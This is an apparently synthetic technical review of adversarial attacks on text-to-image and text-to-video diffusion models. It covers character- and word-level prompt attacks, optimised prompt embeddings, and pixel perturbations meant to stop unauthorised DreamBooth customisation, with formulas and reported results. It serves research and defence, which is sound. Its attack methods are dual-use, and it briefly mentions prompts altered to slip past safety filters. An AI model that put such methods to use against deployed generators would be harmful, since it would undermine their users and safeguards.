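# Adversarial prompts in text-to-image models and whether they help to make adversarial images

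## How prompts and images enter a diffusion model, and what image protection tries to do

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, a family of such models whose weights anyone can download, works by diffusion. It starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. Users can also train the model a little further on a handful of photographs, so that it produces new pictures of the person they show, or new work in the style of the artist who made them. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can be used without the person's consent to make fake news pictures of celebrities and harmful images that target particular people.

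One response is to add a protective perturbation to a photograph before publishing it. This is a change to the image's pixels, small enough that viewers hardly notice it, meant to spoil whatever a generative model later makes from the image. Attackers can also alter the prompt. An adversarial prompt is text changed so that the model's output departs from what the original text described. Researchers have mostly studied attacks on prompts and attacks on images separately, although the same network processes prompt and image, and both affect the same error.

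### From prompt to picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the architecture behind Stable Diffusion, which saves computation by running diffusion on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder's encoder $\mathcal{E}$ shrinks an image $x$ to a smaller array $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, called the latent, and its decoder rebuilds an image from a latent. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, version 1.5 shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and produces a latent with four channels. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, which holds 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers. A change to the pixels can affect the rest of the model only if it changes the latent.

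The prompt enters separately, through a tokeniser and a text encoder. The tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an index in a fixed dictionary. A look-up table replaces each index with a vector, and the text encoder, a neural network, processes these vectors together. Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its text encoder from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions. ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-clip-text-encoder*, a published copy of this encoder, has a dictionary of 49,408 tokens, 12 layers, 77 token positions and 768 numbers per position. Padding fills the positions that a short prompt leaves empty. The output, 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, is the prompt embedding, which is written $c$ below.

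A word's look-up vector is the same in every sentence, but its vector in the prompt embedding also depends on the words before it, because the encoder mixes them in. Methods that optimise look-up vectors therefore act at an earlier stage than methods that optimise the prompt embedding, even where both vectors are called "embeddings". The dimensions of the prompt embedding also differ between versions of Stable Diffusion, so one optimised for version 1.5 does not fit version 2.1. *Anti-Diffusion* (2025), a protection method built on version 2.1, uses an embedding of 77 by 1,024.

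Training the model requires noisy latents. For a timestep $t$ between 1 and 1,000, the training procedure mixes the latent with random noise $\epsilon$, drawn from a standard normal distribution:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ comes from a fixed schedule and falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. Where it equals 0.25, for instance, the mixture holds half the original latent plus 0.87 times the noise. A large network, the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, receives $z_t$, the timestep and the prompt embedding, and predicts the noise. The denoising loss is its squared error:

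$$L(\theta, x, c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random timesteps and random noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this average small over a very large set of captioned images. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise and the program removes part of it. After dozens of steps, the program passes the final latent to the decoder.

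Inside the denoiser, image features read from the prompt through layers of cross-attention. Let $\varphi(z_t)$ be the features at some layer, one row for each of $N$ positions in the image, and let $c$ have one row for each of the 77 tokens. Three trained matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn these into queries, keys and values:

$$Q = \varphi(z_t)\,W_Q,\qquad K = c\,W_K,\qquad V = c\,W_V$$

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

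Here $d$ is the length of a query or key. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives each image position a score for every token, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. With three tokens and scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The position then receives the weighted average of the value vectors, which comes mostly from the first token.

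The prompt embedding enters this formula through $K$, which influences which tokens a position attends to, and through $V$, which supplies what the position receives. The image enters only through $Q$. ferrotorch's *sd v1 5 unet*, a copy of the roughly 860-million-weight denoiser, has cross-attention in three of the four blocks that shrink the features and three of the four that enlarge them. A disturbance in the prompt embedding therefore reaches the denoiser at many depths.

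### Customisation

Customisation means fine-tuning a generator on a few images so that it can reproduce a person, an object or a style. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method that image protection most often tries to defeat. It needs three to five photographs of the subject. The user labels them all with the same instance prompt, which combines an identifier with a class noun, as in "a photo of sks person", and fine-tunes the model until the identifier stands for the subject. The prompt "a photo of sks person on a beach" then produces an image of that person on a beach.

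The identifier should have as little meaning as possible to the model before fine-tuning. Ruiz and colleagues found that ordinary English words work poorly because the model first has to unlearn their meaning. Random strings can also be a problem, because the tokenizer may split them into single letters, which have strong associations. They instead pick rare tokens from the tokenizer's vocabulary. "Sks" is the usual choice in the protection literature and the default that a protector can guess.

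Fine-tuning on so few pictures has side effects. The model may begin to draw every person as this person, or to repeat the poses in the photographs. DreamBooth counters both with pictures that the original model generated from a general prompt such as "a photo of person", and trains on them alongside the real photographs. In the form that Le and colleagues give for Stable Diffusion, the loss has two terms:

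$$L_{db} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}, t', c_{pr})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

In the first term, $z_t$ is the noisy latent of a real photograph and $c$ is the embedding of the instance prompt. In the second, $z'_{t'}$ is the noisy latent of a generated picture, $c_{pr}$ is the embedding of the general prompt, and $\epsilon'$ and $t'$ are the noise and timestep for that picture. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

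*Make the Most of Everything* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) prints this loss with the two prompts swapped, pairing the real photographs with "a photo of person" and the generated ones with the identifier. As printed, the loss would teach the model to attach the identifier to everybody except the victim. This is almost certainly a notation error, since the paper's attack formula and experiments pair the victim's photographs with the instance prompt.

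In their experiments, Le and colleagues fine-tune the text encoder together with the denoiser for 1,000 steps, so the same words produce a different prompt embedding after customisation. Anyone who optimises an embedding against the original model is therefore working with a text encoder that the exploiter's training will change.

Textual Inversion changes far less. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, freeze the denoiser and the text encoder and add one new entry to the look-up table, a made-up word $S_*$ with vector $v$. They then search for the vector that gives the lowest denoising loss on the user's images:

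$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v))\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $c(v)$ is the embedding of a sentence such as "A photo of $S_*$". In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the whole result of the training is 768 numbers. The likeness suffers for it: in the comparison that Ruiz and colleagues ran on Stable Diffusion, human judges preferred DreamBooth for faithfulness to the subject in 68% of cases and Textual Inversion in 22%.

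LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way of fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it for language models, and users of image generators now commonly combine it with DreamBooth. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ its output. For a matrix of 768 by 768, $B$ might be 768 by 4 and $A$ 4 by 768, which leaves 6,144 numbers to train in place of 589,824. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

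DreamBooth, Textual Inversion and LoRA all lower the same denoising loss on the victim's pictures. Protection takes advantage of this by adding a perturbation that makes the loss hard to reduce, which has some chance of working whichever method the exploiter picks.

### Perturbations within a pixel budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that a tiny, deliberately chosen change causes a network to misclassify. It also reported that other networks often misclassify the same images, even when trained on a different training set. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". They shift every pixel in the direction that increases the network's error. Random noise of the same size usually does little because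 its effects on the output largely cancel out.

Image protection borrows the technique and replaces the classifier's error with the denoising loss. The protector looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i| \le \eta \ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

The limit $\eta$ is the pixel budget. The protector publishes $x+\delta$ and keeps $x$ private. An exploiter then collects the published images and fine-tunes a model on them. Le and colleagues point out that protecting images this way is harder than fooling a classifier, because the model under attack does not exist until the exploiter trains it on the perturbed images.

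The standard tool for the search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits to Madry and colleagues. In spite of its name it climbs here, because the protector wants a higher loss. One update is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\eta}\!\left(x^{k} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^k} L\big)\right)$$

where $\nabla_{x^k} L$ is the gradient, which tells for each pixel value how the loss would change if that value rose slightly, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\eta}$ moves any value that has strayed beyond the budget back to its edge.

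With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, a colour value that starts at 0.400, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, may end anywhere between 0.350 and 0.450. If its gradient is $+0.0003$, the first step takes it to 0.405. A gradient of $+3$ would do the same, because only the sign counts. If the sign stays positive, the value reaches 0.450 after ten steps. An eleventh step would make it 0.455, and the projection returns it to 0.450. With a diffusion model the signs are less steady, because the loss is an average over timesteps and noise that no program computes in full. The Anti-DreamBooth code draws one random timestep and fresh noise for each image at every step and takes the gradient from those.

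Screens store each colour value in whole levels from 0 to 255. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 is about 13 levels. Many programs, however, rescale pixels to run from $-1$ to 1, where 0.05 is only about 6 levels. The blogger tuananhbui89's function-by-function walkthrough shows that the Anti-DreamBooth code loads images and clips the perturbation on this wider scale. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives its budget as 16/255 within the range from $-1$ to 1, which is 8 levels, though a reader used to the 0-to-1 scale would take it for 16. Tang and colleagues give a budget of 0.05 and a step of 0.005 without naming a scale, but they follow Anti-DreamBooth's attack settings, so the budget is probably about 6 levels. A comparison between papers that ignores the scale can be wrong by a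 factor of two about how much each method was allowed to change the pixels.

### Measuring protection

Le and colleagues count a defence as successful if the customised model's pictures are of awful quality, show no recognisable human, or show somebody else. No single metric measures all three outcomes, so protection papers report several, all computed on pictures the exploiter's model generates after training on protected photographs.

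The face detection failure rate (FDFR) is the share of these pictures in which a face detector, RetinaFace, finds no face. When it does find one, identity score matching (ISM) compares that face with the real person. A recognition network, ArcFace, turns the face into a vector, and ISM measures how closely its direction matches that of the average vector of the person's clean photographs. The values Le and colleagues report behave as a similarity, although they call the measure a cosine distance. The values are high for unprotected photographs and fall when protection works.

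*SER-FIQ* (Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, 2020), which protection papers often write as SER-FQA, rates how usable a face picture is for recognition. It runs the picture through a recognition network 100 times, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and measures how far apart the resulting vectors are. The score is near 1 when the vectors are close together and near 0 when they are widely scattered.

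BRISQUE can score images that don't contain a face. Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik (2012), in *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain*, designed it to estimate how much distortions have reduced an image's "naturalness", based on the statistics of local brightness. Scores usually range from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean better quality, according to MathWorks, whose MATLAB software includes BRISQUE.

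The Fréchet inception distance (FID), from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), compares two whole sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every picture to a vector of features. With $m$ and $C$ as the mean and covariance of the features in one set, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ as those in the other,

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

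where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Generated pictures that look nothing like real ones score high.

The table gives the direction of each metric and the values Tang and colleagues measured for unprotected photographs. They used faces from the VGGFace2 collection and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Metric | Stronger protection | Unprotected, "a photo of sks person" | Unprotected, "a dslr portrait of sks person" |
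|---|---|---|---|
| FDFR | higher | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ISM | lower | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| SER-FIQ | lower | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| BRISQUE | higher | 10.96 | 1.27 |
| FID | higher | 185.61 | 218.03 |

Changing only the prompt lowers ISM from 0.72 to 0.53, so a protected image's score is hard to interpret without the unprotected score for the same prompt. The baseline also varies between papers. Le and colleagues measured an unprotected ISM of 0.63 for "a photo of sks person" on VGGFace2, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 50 people, whereas Tang and colleagues used 16 people from each dataset.

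The quality scores can also mislead when used alone. Le and colleagues varied the budget of their own perturbation. At 0.01, BRISQUE rose from 15.61 to 33.03, which suggests much worse image quality. But the pictures still showed the person, with ISM falling only from 0.63 to 0.58 and the detector finding a face in 92% of them. ISM fell to 0.33 at the default budget of 0.05 and to 0.21 at 0.10, where the perturbation was much easier to see. By contrast, *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (2025) tries to make the exploiter's model produce clean pictures of a different person, so good image quality with a low ISM counts as success. FDFR and ISM are the main scores for judging whether a victim is still recognisable.

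### Attacking the prompt and attacking the image

The denoising loss $L(\theta, x, c)$ depends on the image $x$ and the prompt embedding $c$, and it has a gradient with respect to each. PGD on the pixels holds $c$ fixed and changes $x$. An attacker can instead hold $x$ fixed and change $c$ by gradient steps until the denoiser fails. The result is an adversarial prompt embedding. Nobody has to look at the embedding, so the change needs no size limit to keep it inconspicuous.

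An adversarial prompt is of no direct use to someone who wants to protect a photograph, because the protector publishes only the pixels and the exploiter writes their own prompt. Weaknesses found by attacking the prompt can help only if they can be used to change the pixels. Tang and colleagues argue that this is possible, and built a protection method, DADiff, on that idea. The question is whether finding a prompt embedding that makes the denoiser fail leads to a better perturbation of the image, or whether the same effort spent on the pixels alone would work as well.

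## Changing characters and words to mislead the text encoder

An attack on a written prompt can only add, delete or replace characters. There is no word halfway between "bear" and "beer", so an attacker cannot change text in small steps along a gradient, as PGD does with pixels, and most methods search through candidate spellings. The attacks below aim to make the image depart from an ordinary, harmless prompt, while some other attackers alter prompts to get forbidden images past a service's safety filter.

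A search needs a score for each candidate. The most common one compares outputs of the text encoder. With $p$ for the original prompt, $p'$ for the altered one and $\tau$ for the text encoder, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{p'}\ \cos\big(\tau(p),\tau(p')\big),\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6.

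The denoiser does not appear in this formula. It receives the prompt only as an embedding, so an edit that leaves the embedding unchanged cannot change the picture. The attacker assumes that a large change in the embedding will change the picture a lot. If so, the attacker needs only the CLIP text encoder during the search. Scoring a candidate takes one pass through the encoder, which is far less computation than generating a picture.

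### Five added characters

*A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) describes a query-free attack, in which the attacker never queries the image generator. The paper contrasts it with an earlier method that needed 10,000 queries for each adversarial prompt. The attack keeps the original prompt intact and adds one five-character "word".

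They tried three ways of finding the word. The greedy search picks the five characters that lower the similarity most. The genetic algorithm keeps a pool of 20 candidates, mutates them and scores the results, for 50 rounds. The third is a version of PGD for text. It treats the added word as a choice among candidate tokens and takes 100 gradient steps on that choice. (An attacker who can change the prompt embedding itself needs no such detour.)

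The test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate ten images for each of 20 prompts written by ChatGPT. Each image was given a CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the original prompt and the image. A good match scores only about 0.3. The average was 0.277 without an attack, and five random characters lowered it only to 0.271. The greedy search lowered it to 0.255, PGD to 0.226 and the genetic algorithm to 0.203.

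One altered prompt shows how hard such effects are to explain. For "A black bicycle against a brick wall", the search found a string beginning with "E" that lowered the score from 0.293 to 0.217, and the model drew something like the robot from the film *WALL-E*. The combination of "wall" and "E" accounts for little of this drop. When Zhuang and colleagues tested it by adding only "E", adding "WALLE", and writing "wall-E", the scores were 0.297, 0.291 and 0.285.

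A targeted variant tries to remove one object and leave the rest of the scene alone. To erase "a young man", the attacker writes $n$ pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they end with "and a young man", and subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair. Call the difference for pair $i$ $d_i$. The attacker then keeps the dimensions $j$ in which the differences agree in sign:

$$I_j = 1 \ \text{ if }\ \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sign}(d_{i,j})\Big| > \varepsilon n,\qquad \text{otherwise } I_j=0$$

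The paper sets $n=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.9$, so the sum must exceed 9 and all ten pairs have to agree, although the paper calls this a majority vote. The attack then minimises the same cosine similarity over the selected dimensions only. The genetic algorithm lowered the score for the targeted object from 0.229 to 0.186. The paper also claims that the rest of the scene is preserved, and its evidence is a set of sample pictures.

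*Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) also uses this objective in auditing, to check which model an online service really runs. The method adds a suffix to an ordinary prompt and changes the suffix step by step to lower the similarity, until the target model's picture shows a different concept. It records that prompt and the one from the step before, which still gave the right picture. The search does use the generator, but only to decide when to stop.

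### Replacing characters inside the prompt

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same objective and target, Stable Diffusion 1.4, but allows more kinds of edit. A genetic algorithm first replaces three characters anywhere in the prompt. In each round, it either tries a new character at a position it has already changed, or restores one original character and replaces another, which keeps the total at three. The prompts with the lowest similarity go on to the next round.

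The second stage uses Monte Carlo tree search to add three more characters to the end of the prompt. The root of the tree is a prompt from the first stage, and each branch adds one character. The program follows the branches with the lowest average similarity so far, adds a new character, and fills the remaining places at random several times to estimate how promising the branch is. It then uses the results to update the averages higher up the tree. An average would hide a rare but very effective suffix, so the program also stores the best random completion. The final prompt is the one with the lowest similarity from either stage.

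Xia and colleagues tested short prompts of the form "A photo of [class name]" for ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, and long prompts written by ChatGPT-4. They generated 50 images per class. The table compares the full attack with reduced versions. Lower CLIP scores and higher FID mean a stronger attack.

| Version | CLIP score, short | FID, short | CLIP score, long | FID, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
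| No attack | 0.279 | 18.5 | 0.318 | 18.0 |
| Searched suffix only | 0.259 | 26.7 | 0.323 | 16.0 |
| Three replacements only | 0.163 | 65.6 | 0.256 | 29.9 |
| Three replacements and a fixed suffix such as "###" | 0.160 | 110.8 | 0.257 | 74.4 |
| Full attack | 0.149 | 118.9 | 0.253 | 79.3 |

Most of the fall in the CLIP score comes from the three replacements. A searched suffix alone barely changes the score for short prompts and doesn't change it for long ones. Adding three fixed characters raises FID by 45 points on both short and long prompts, and searching for better characters adds only another 8 points on short prompts and 5 on long ones. These FID results don't support Xia and colleagues' claim that the second stage's effect comes from the search and not from the extra length.

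The short prompts also make the attack easier. In "A photo of a hen", only the class name describes what to draw, and three replacements can remove every letter of "hen". A human illustrator given the result would not draw a hen either, yet all three of the paper's metrics would count the model's failure to draw one as a successful attack.

### Whether a displaced embedding spoils the output

The alternative is to generate pictures for each candidate and score the pictures. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, did this with errors that people plausibly make: typing mistakes, look-alike characters and words that sound similar. Their attack first drops each word in turn to find which affect the pictures most. It then tries five misspellings of the most important word, keeps the one whose pictures differ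 most from the originals, and moves on to the next word if necessary.

They noticed that a misspelling could score well on one of their formulas whether or not the pictures had changed. The formula used CLIP's embedding of the altered text as well as the pictures, so shifting that embedding could be enough. They developed other formulas that leave out the altered text and measure how well the pictures match the original prompt.

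*T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to video and compared it directly with the query-free attack. It targeted four text-to-video diffusion models: ModelScope, CogVideoX, Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo. A semantic score from 0 to 100, computed by a network trained on videos and captions, measures how well the video matches the original prompt. A temporal score measures how much moves from frame to frame.

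One version of the attack, T2VAttack-S, replaces up to three important words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. The other, T2VAttack-I, tries 64 randomly chosen words in front of the prompt and keeps the most harmful one. Each trial requires generating a video, which can take up to 50 minutes on HunyuanVideo at the highest quality, although the experiments used two-second clips.

Original semantic scores were between 79.8 and 83.0. Synonyms lowered them by 24.2 to 27.1 points, and a single added word lowered them by 21.4 to 30.1. On ModelScope, putting one irrelevant word before the prompt lowered the score by 25.1 points, slightly more than deleting the prompt's most important word (21.8 points). When Li and colleagues put "diffuser" before a prompt about a cyclist racing through a city, CogVideoX produced neither cyclist nor bicycle. Attacks on motion could be even stronger.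 One added word lowered Open-Sora's temporal score from 67.9 to 5.5, which indicates a nearly still image.

The query-free attack, adapted to each model's own text encoder, lowered the semantic score by at most 3.3 points. ModelScope builds on Stable Diffusion and uses a CLIP text encoder, so an unfamiliar encoder cannot explain the small effect on that model. The search did move ModelScope's prompt embeddings, by an average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) of 0.14 to 0.26, depending on the search method. T2VAttack-I moved them by 0.21 and did about eight times the damage. Within each query-free search method, the rank correlation between how far an embedding moved and how much the video was damaged was between 0.01 and 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement.

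Part of the gap arises because T2VAttack-I selects its word by the same score used in the comparison. But Xia and colleagues also found much smaller effects from the query-free attack on still images than its inventors had. The table shows the result of the strongest search method in each test.

| Test of the query-free attack | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues, 20 prompts | 0.277 | 0.203 | −27% |
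| Xia and colleagues, short prompts | 0.279 | 0.257 | −8% |
| Xia and colleagues, long prompts | 0.318 | 0.313 | −2% |
| Li and colleagues, ModelScope video | 81.1 | 77.8 | −4% |

Xia and colleagues trace Stable Diffusion's fragility to its text encoder, whereas Li and colleagues conclude that how far the encoder's output shifts is not tied to how badly the video is damaged. Both can be right, because every edit to a prompt passes through the text encoder, but the denoiser may respond strongly to some changes in the embedding and hardly at all to others of the same size. Extreme changes probably do matter. CAHS-Attack brought the cosine similarity on short prompts down to 0.185, much lower than anything in the video test, and its pictures were far from what the original prompts described. For moderate changes, cosine similarity is a poor guide to what will go wrong, so an attacker who wants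 the denoiser to fail has reason to measure the denoiser's own error.

### When the altered prompt means something else

Prompt attacks still work on recent systems. Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2026) report in *RT2I-Bench* that the most effective attacks succeed more than 60% of the time on most of the text-to-image models they tested, though the meaning of that rate depends on what counts as a success. They also collected 1,439 prompts that produce mismatched or attacker-chosen images across a wide range of systems.

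Automatic metrics can easily overcount successful attacks. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two character edits per caption and inspected the results by eye. The attack had changed "grizzly bear" to "grizzly beer", "stop sign" to "shop sign", "bananas" to "bandanas", and a surf board on a wave to a "smurf board on a pave", and the model drew what the new captions described. A metric that compares the picture with the original caption counts each of these as a successful attack, although the model made no mistake.

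Word-level attacks have the same problem. Li and colleagues concede that changing "two pandas" to "two women" may not be a valid adversarial example, so they restrict replacements to synonyms. But WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word. In their published examples, a kangaroo "boxing" with another becomes a kangaroo "package" with another, and "panda" becomes "ailurus", the scientific name for the red panda's genus, so a video of a red panda would be a correct response. Inserted words can also name things to draw, as when "murrelet", a seabird, is added before a koala playing the piano. Even the sound-alike errors of Gao and colleagues include "a read ball" for "a red ball".

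Chanakya, Harsha and Singh (2024), in *Robustness of Generative Adversarial CLIPs*, proposed that an attack may not create new English words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues implement this constraint by counting the dictionary words in the prompt before and after each edit, and accepting the edit only if the number falls. The program rejects changing "bear" to "beer", which leaves the count unchanged, but accepts changing "grizzly" to "!rizzly", which removes a word while leaving the caption understandable to a reader. It can still let through a new English word that the dictionary lacks, as when "grass" became "grads" in one caption.

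The constraint makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Two edits that obeyed the rule lowered the average CLIP score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on MS-COCO captions from 31.5 to 23.0 (on a scale 100 times larger than the one used above). For "A big burly griezly bear is show with g?rass in the background", the model produced a picture involving a footballer. No reader would take the caption to mean that, so this is a genuine failure of the model. It could reveal something about the network's weaknesses, which a picture of beer produced from the word "beer" could not.

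### Training a text encoder to withstand typos

If small spelling changes move the embedding too far, one remedy is to retrain the encoder so that they don't. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this for CLIP with a method called LEAF. Let $\tau_0$ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $\tau$ the copy in training. The loss compares the original encoder's output for a clean caption with the new encoder's output for the worst misspelling of it:

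$$\min_{\tau}\ \sum_i\ \max_{p_i'}\ \lVert \tau_0(p_i)-\tau(p_i')\rVert_2^2$$

In the chosen version, each $p_i'$ may differ from the caption $p_i$ by one inserted, deleted or replaced character and must obey the dictionary rule. Because the new encoder is trained to match the original encoder's output, it can replace the original in Stable Diffusion without retraining the denoiser.

Finding the worst misspelling for every caption would be slow, so LEAF approximates it in two steps. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one with the highest loss. In a timing test on a smaller CLIP model, this took about 3 seconds for a batch of 128 captions, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer-20, a stronger attack used for evaluation. Training ran for 30 passes over 80,000 captions.

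The gain is clearest in classification. CLIP can sort news articles into four topics by comparing each article's embedding with a picture representing each topic. When Charmer could change one character, accuracy was 44.5% with the ordinary text encoder and 63.3% with the robust one. The robust encoder also helps CLIP find images from misspelled descriptions. With two edits, models robust to both text and image perturbations ranked the right image first in 40% of searches, up from 31%.

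Replacing the text encoder makes CLIP less accurate at image recognition, where it matches a picture against class names. Accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 76.4% to 73.4% when only the text encoder was replaced. With an image encoder already trained to resist pixel perturbations, it fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, or to 65.5% if the new text encoder was trained without the dictionary rule. An encoder that has to give "bear" and "beer" nearly the same embedding is less able to distinguish them, and the embeddings of ImageNet class names did move closer together.

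The benefit for image generation is moderate. The table shows the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 of attacking MS-COCO captions under the dictionary rule. "Similarity" is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered captions.

| Characters changed | Similarity, original encoder | CLIP score, original encoder | Similarity, robust encoder | CLIP score, robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
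| 0 | – | 31.50 | – | 31.00 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 27.53 | 0.87 | 27.96 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 22.96 | 0.73 | 25.23 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 17.42 | 0.49 | 20.25 |

With one edit, the two encoders scored almost the same, and on captions from another collection, Flickr30k, the original scored slightly higher (30.72 against 30.37). The replacement encoder scored higher from two edits on. In SDXL, a later model with two text encoders, replacing both raised the score at two edits from 24.65 to 27.14.

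The table also suggests that cosine similarity is an imperfect predictor of damage. After two edits, the robust encoder's embeddings have a similarity of 0.73 to the originals, and the pictures score 25.23. After one edit, the original encoder's embeddings have a similarity of only 0.56, yet the pictures score better. Similarities from two different encoders are not strictly comparable, but the result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding in video models.

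LEAF addresses only changes of spelling, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not study whole-word replacements. They also warn that perturbations optimised jointly in text and image might still succeed, because they trained the text and image encoders separately. The robust encoder also does not stop an attacker who changes the prompt embedding directly, since that change comes after the encoder has run.

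## Optimising an adversarial prompt embedding

In the first stage of DADiff, Tang and colleagues change the prompt embedding directly with gradient steps. This removes the need to search through spellings, but the resulting embedding may not correspond to any prompt. They call it an adversarial prompt vector (APV), although it consists of 77 vectors, and later use it to guide how they perturb the photographs.

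### Three places to intervene

An attack can change a prompt at any of three stages before it reaches the denoiser: as written text, as the look-up vectors that enter the text encoder, or as the prompt embedding that the encoder outputs.

Attacks on written text must produce something a person could type. Some use gradients to do so, and the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes attacks that optimise an embedding and then convert it back into text. The conversion is difficult because few vectors lie close to a real word, and what counts as close depends on the measure. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) lists the look-up vectors nearest to that of "apple". The list began with "apples", "fruit" and "peach" when ranked by cosine similarity, but included "altrin" and "samanthaprabhu"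 when ranked by straight-line distance.

Textual Inversion works on the look-up vectors, though its purpose is to describe an image and not to make the model fail. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) appears to intervene at the same stage. It adds noise to the embedding of a clean prompt before extracting the prompt's features, and it requires access to the text encoder but not to the denoiser. When an attacker does use the denoiser's error at this stage, the gradient has to travel back through both networks. If $v$ stands for the look-up vectors and the encoder $\tau$ turns them into the embedding $c = \tau(v)$, the chain rule gives

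$$\nabla_v L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_c L,\qquad J=\frac{\partial \tau(v)}{\partial v}$$

The matrix $J$ describes how each number in the encoder's output changes with each number in its input. An attack on the look-up vectors can therefore move the embedding only in directions the encoder can produce. The prompt "a photo of sks person" has five tokens, so this attack can adjust 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers.

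DADiff changes the prompt embedding directly, so it needs only $\nabla_c L$. This gradient passes through the denoiser, via the keys and values of its cross-attention layers, but not through the text encoder. The embedding consists of 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, and DADiff can adjust all 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers independently. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which searches for adversarial text, flattens the same 77 vectors into one to compare prompts.

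The embedding of "a photo of sks person" holds one vector for a start marker, five for the words, one for an end marker and 70 for padding. Stable Diffusion 1.5 pads short prompts by repeating the end marker, and the resulting vectors strongly affect the picture. *STEDiff* (2026) explains that later vectors accumulate the meaning of the whole prompt. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, swapped the end-marker vectors, including padding, between the prompts in 3,000 pairs. The pictures tended to match the prompt that supplied the end markers rather than the one that supplied the words.

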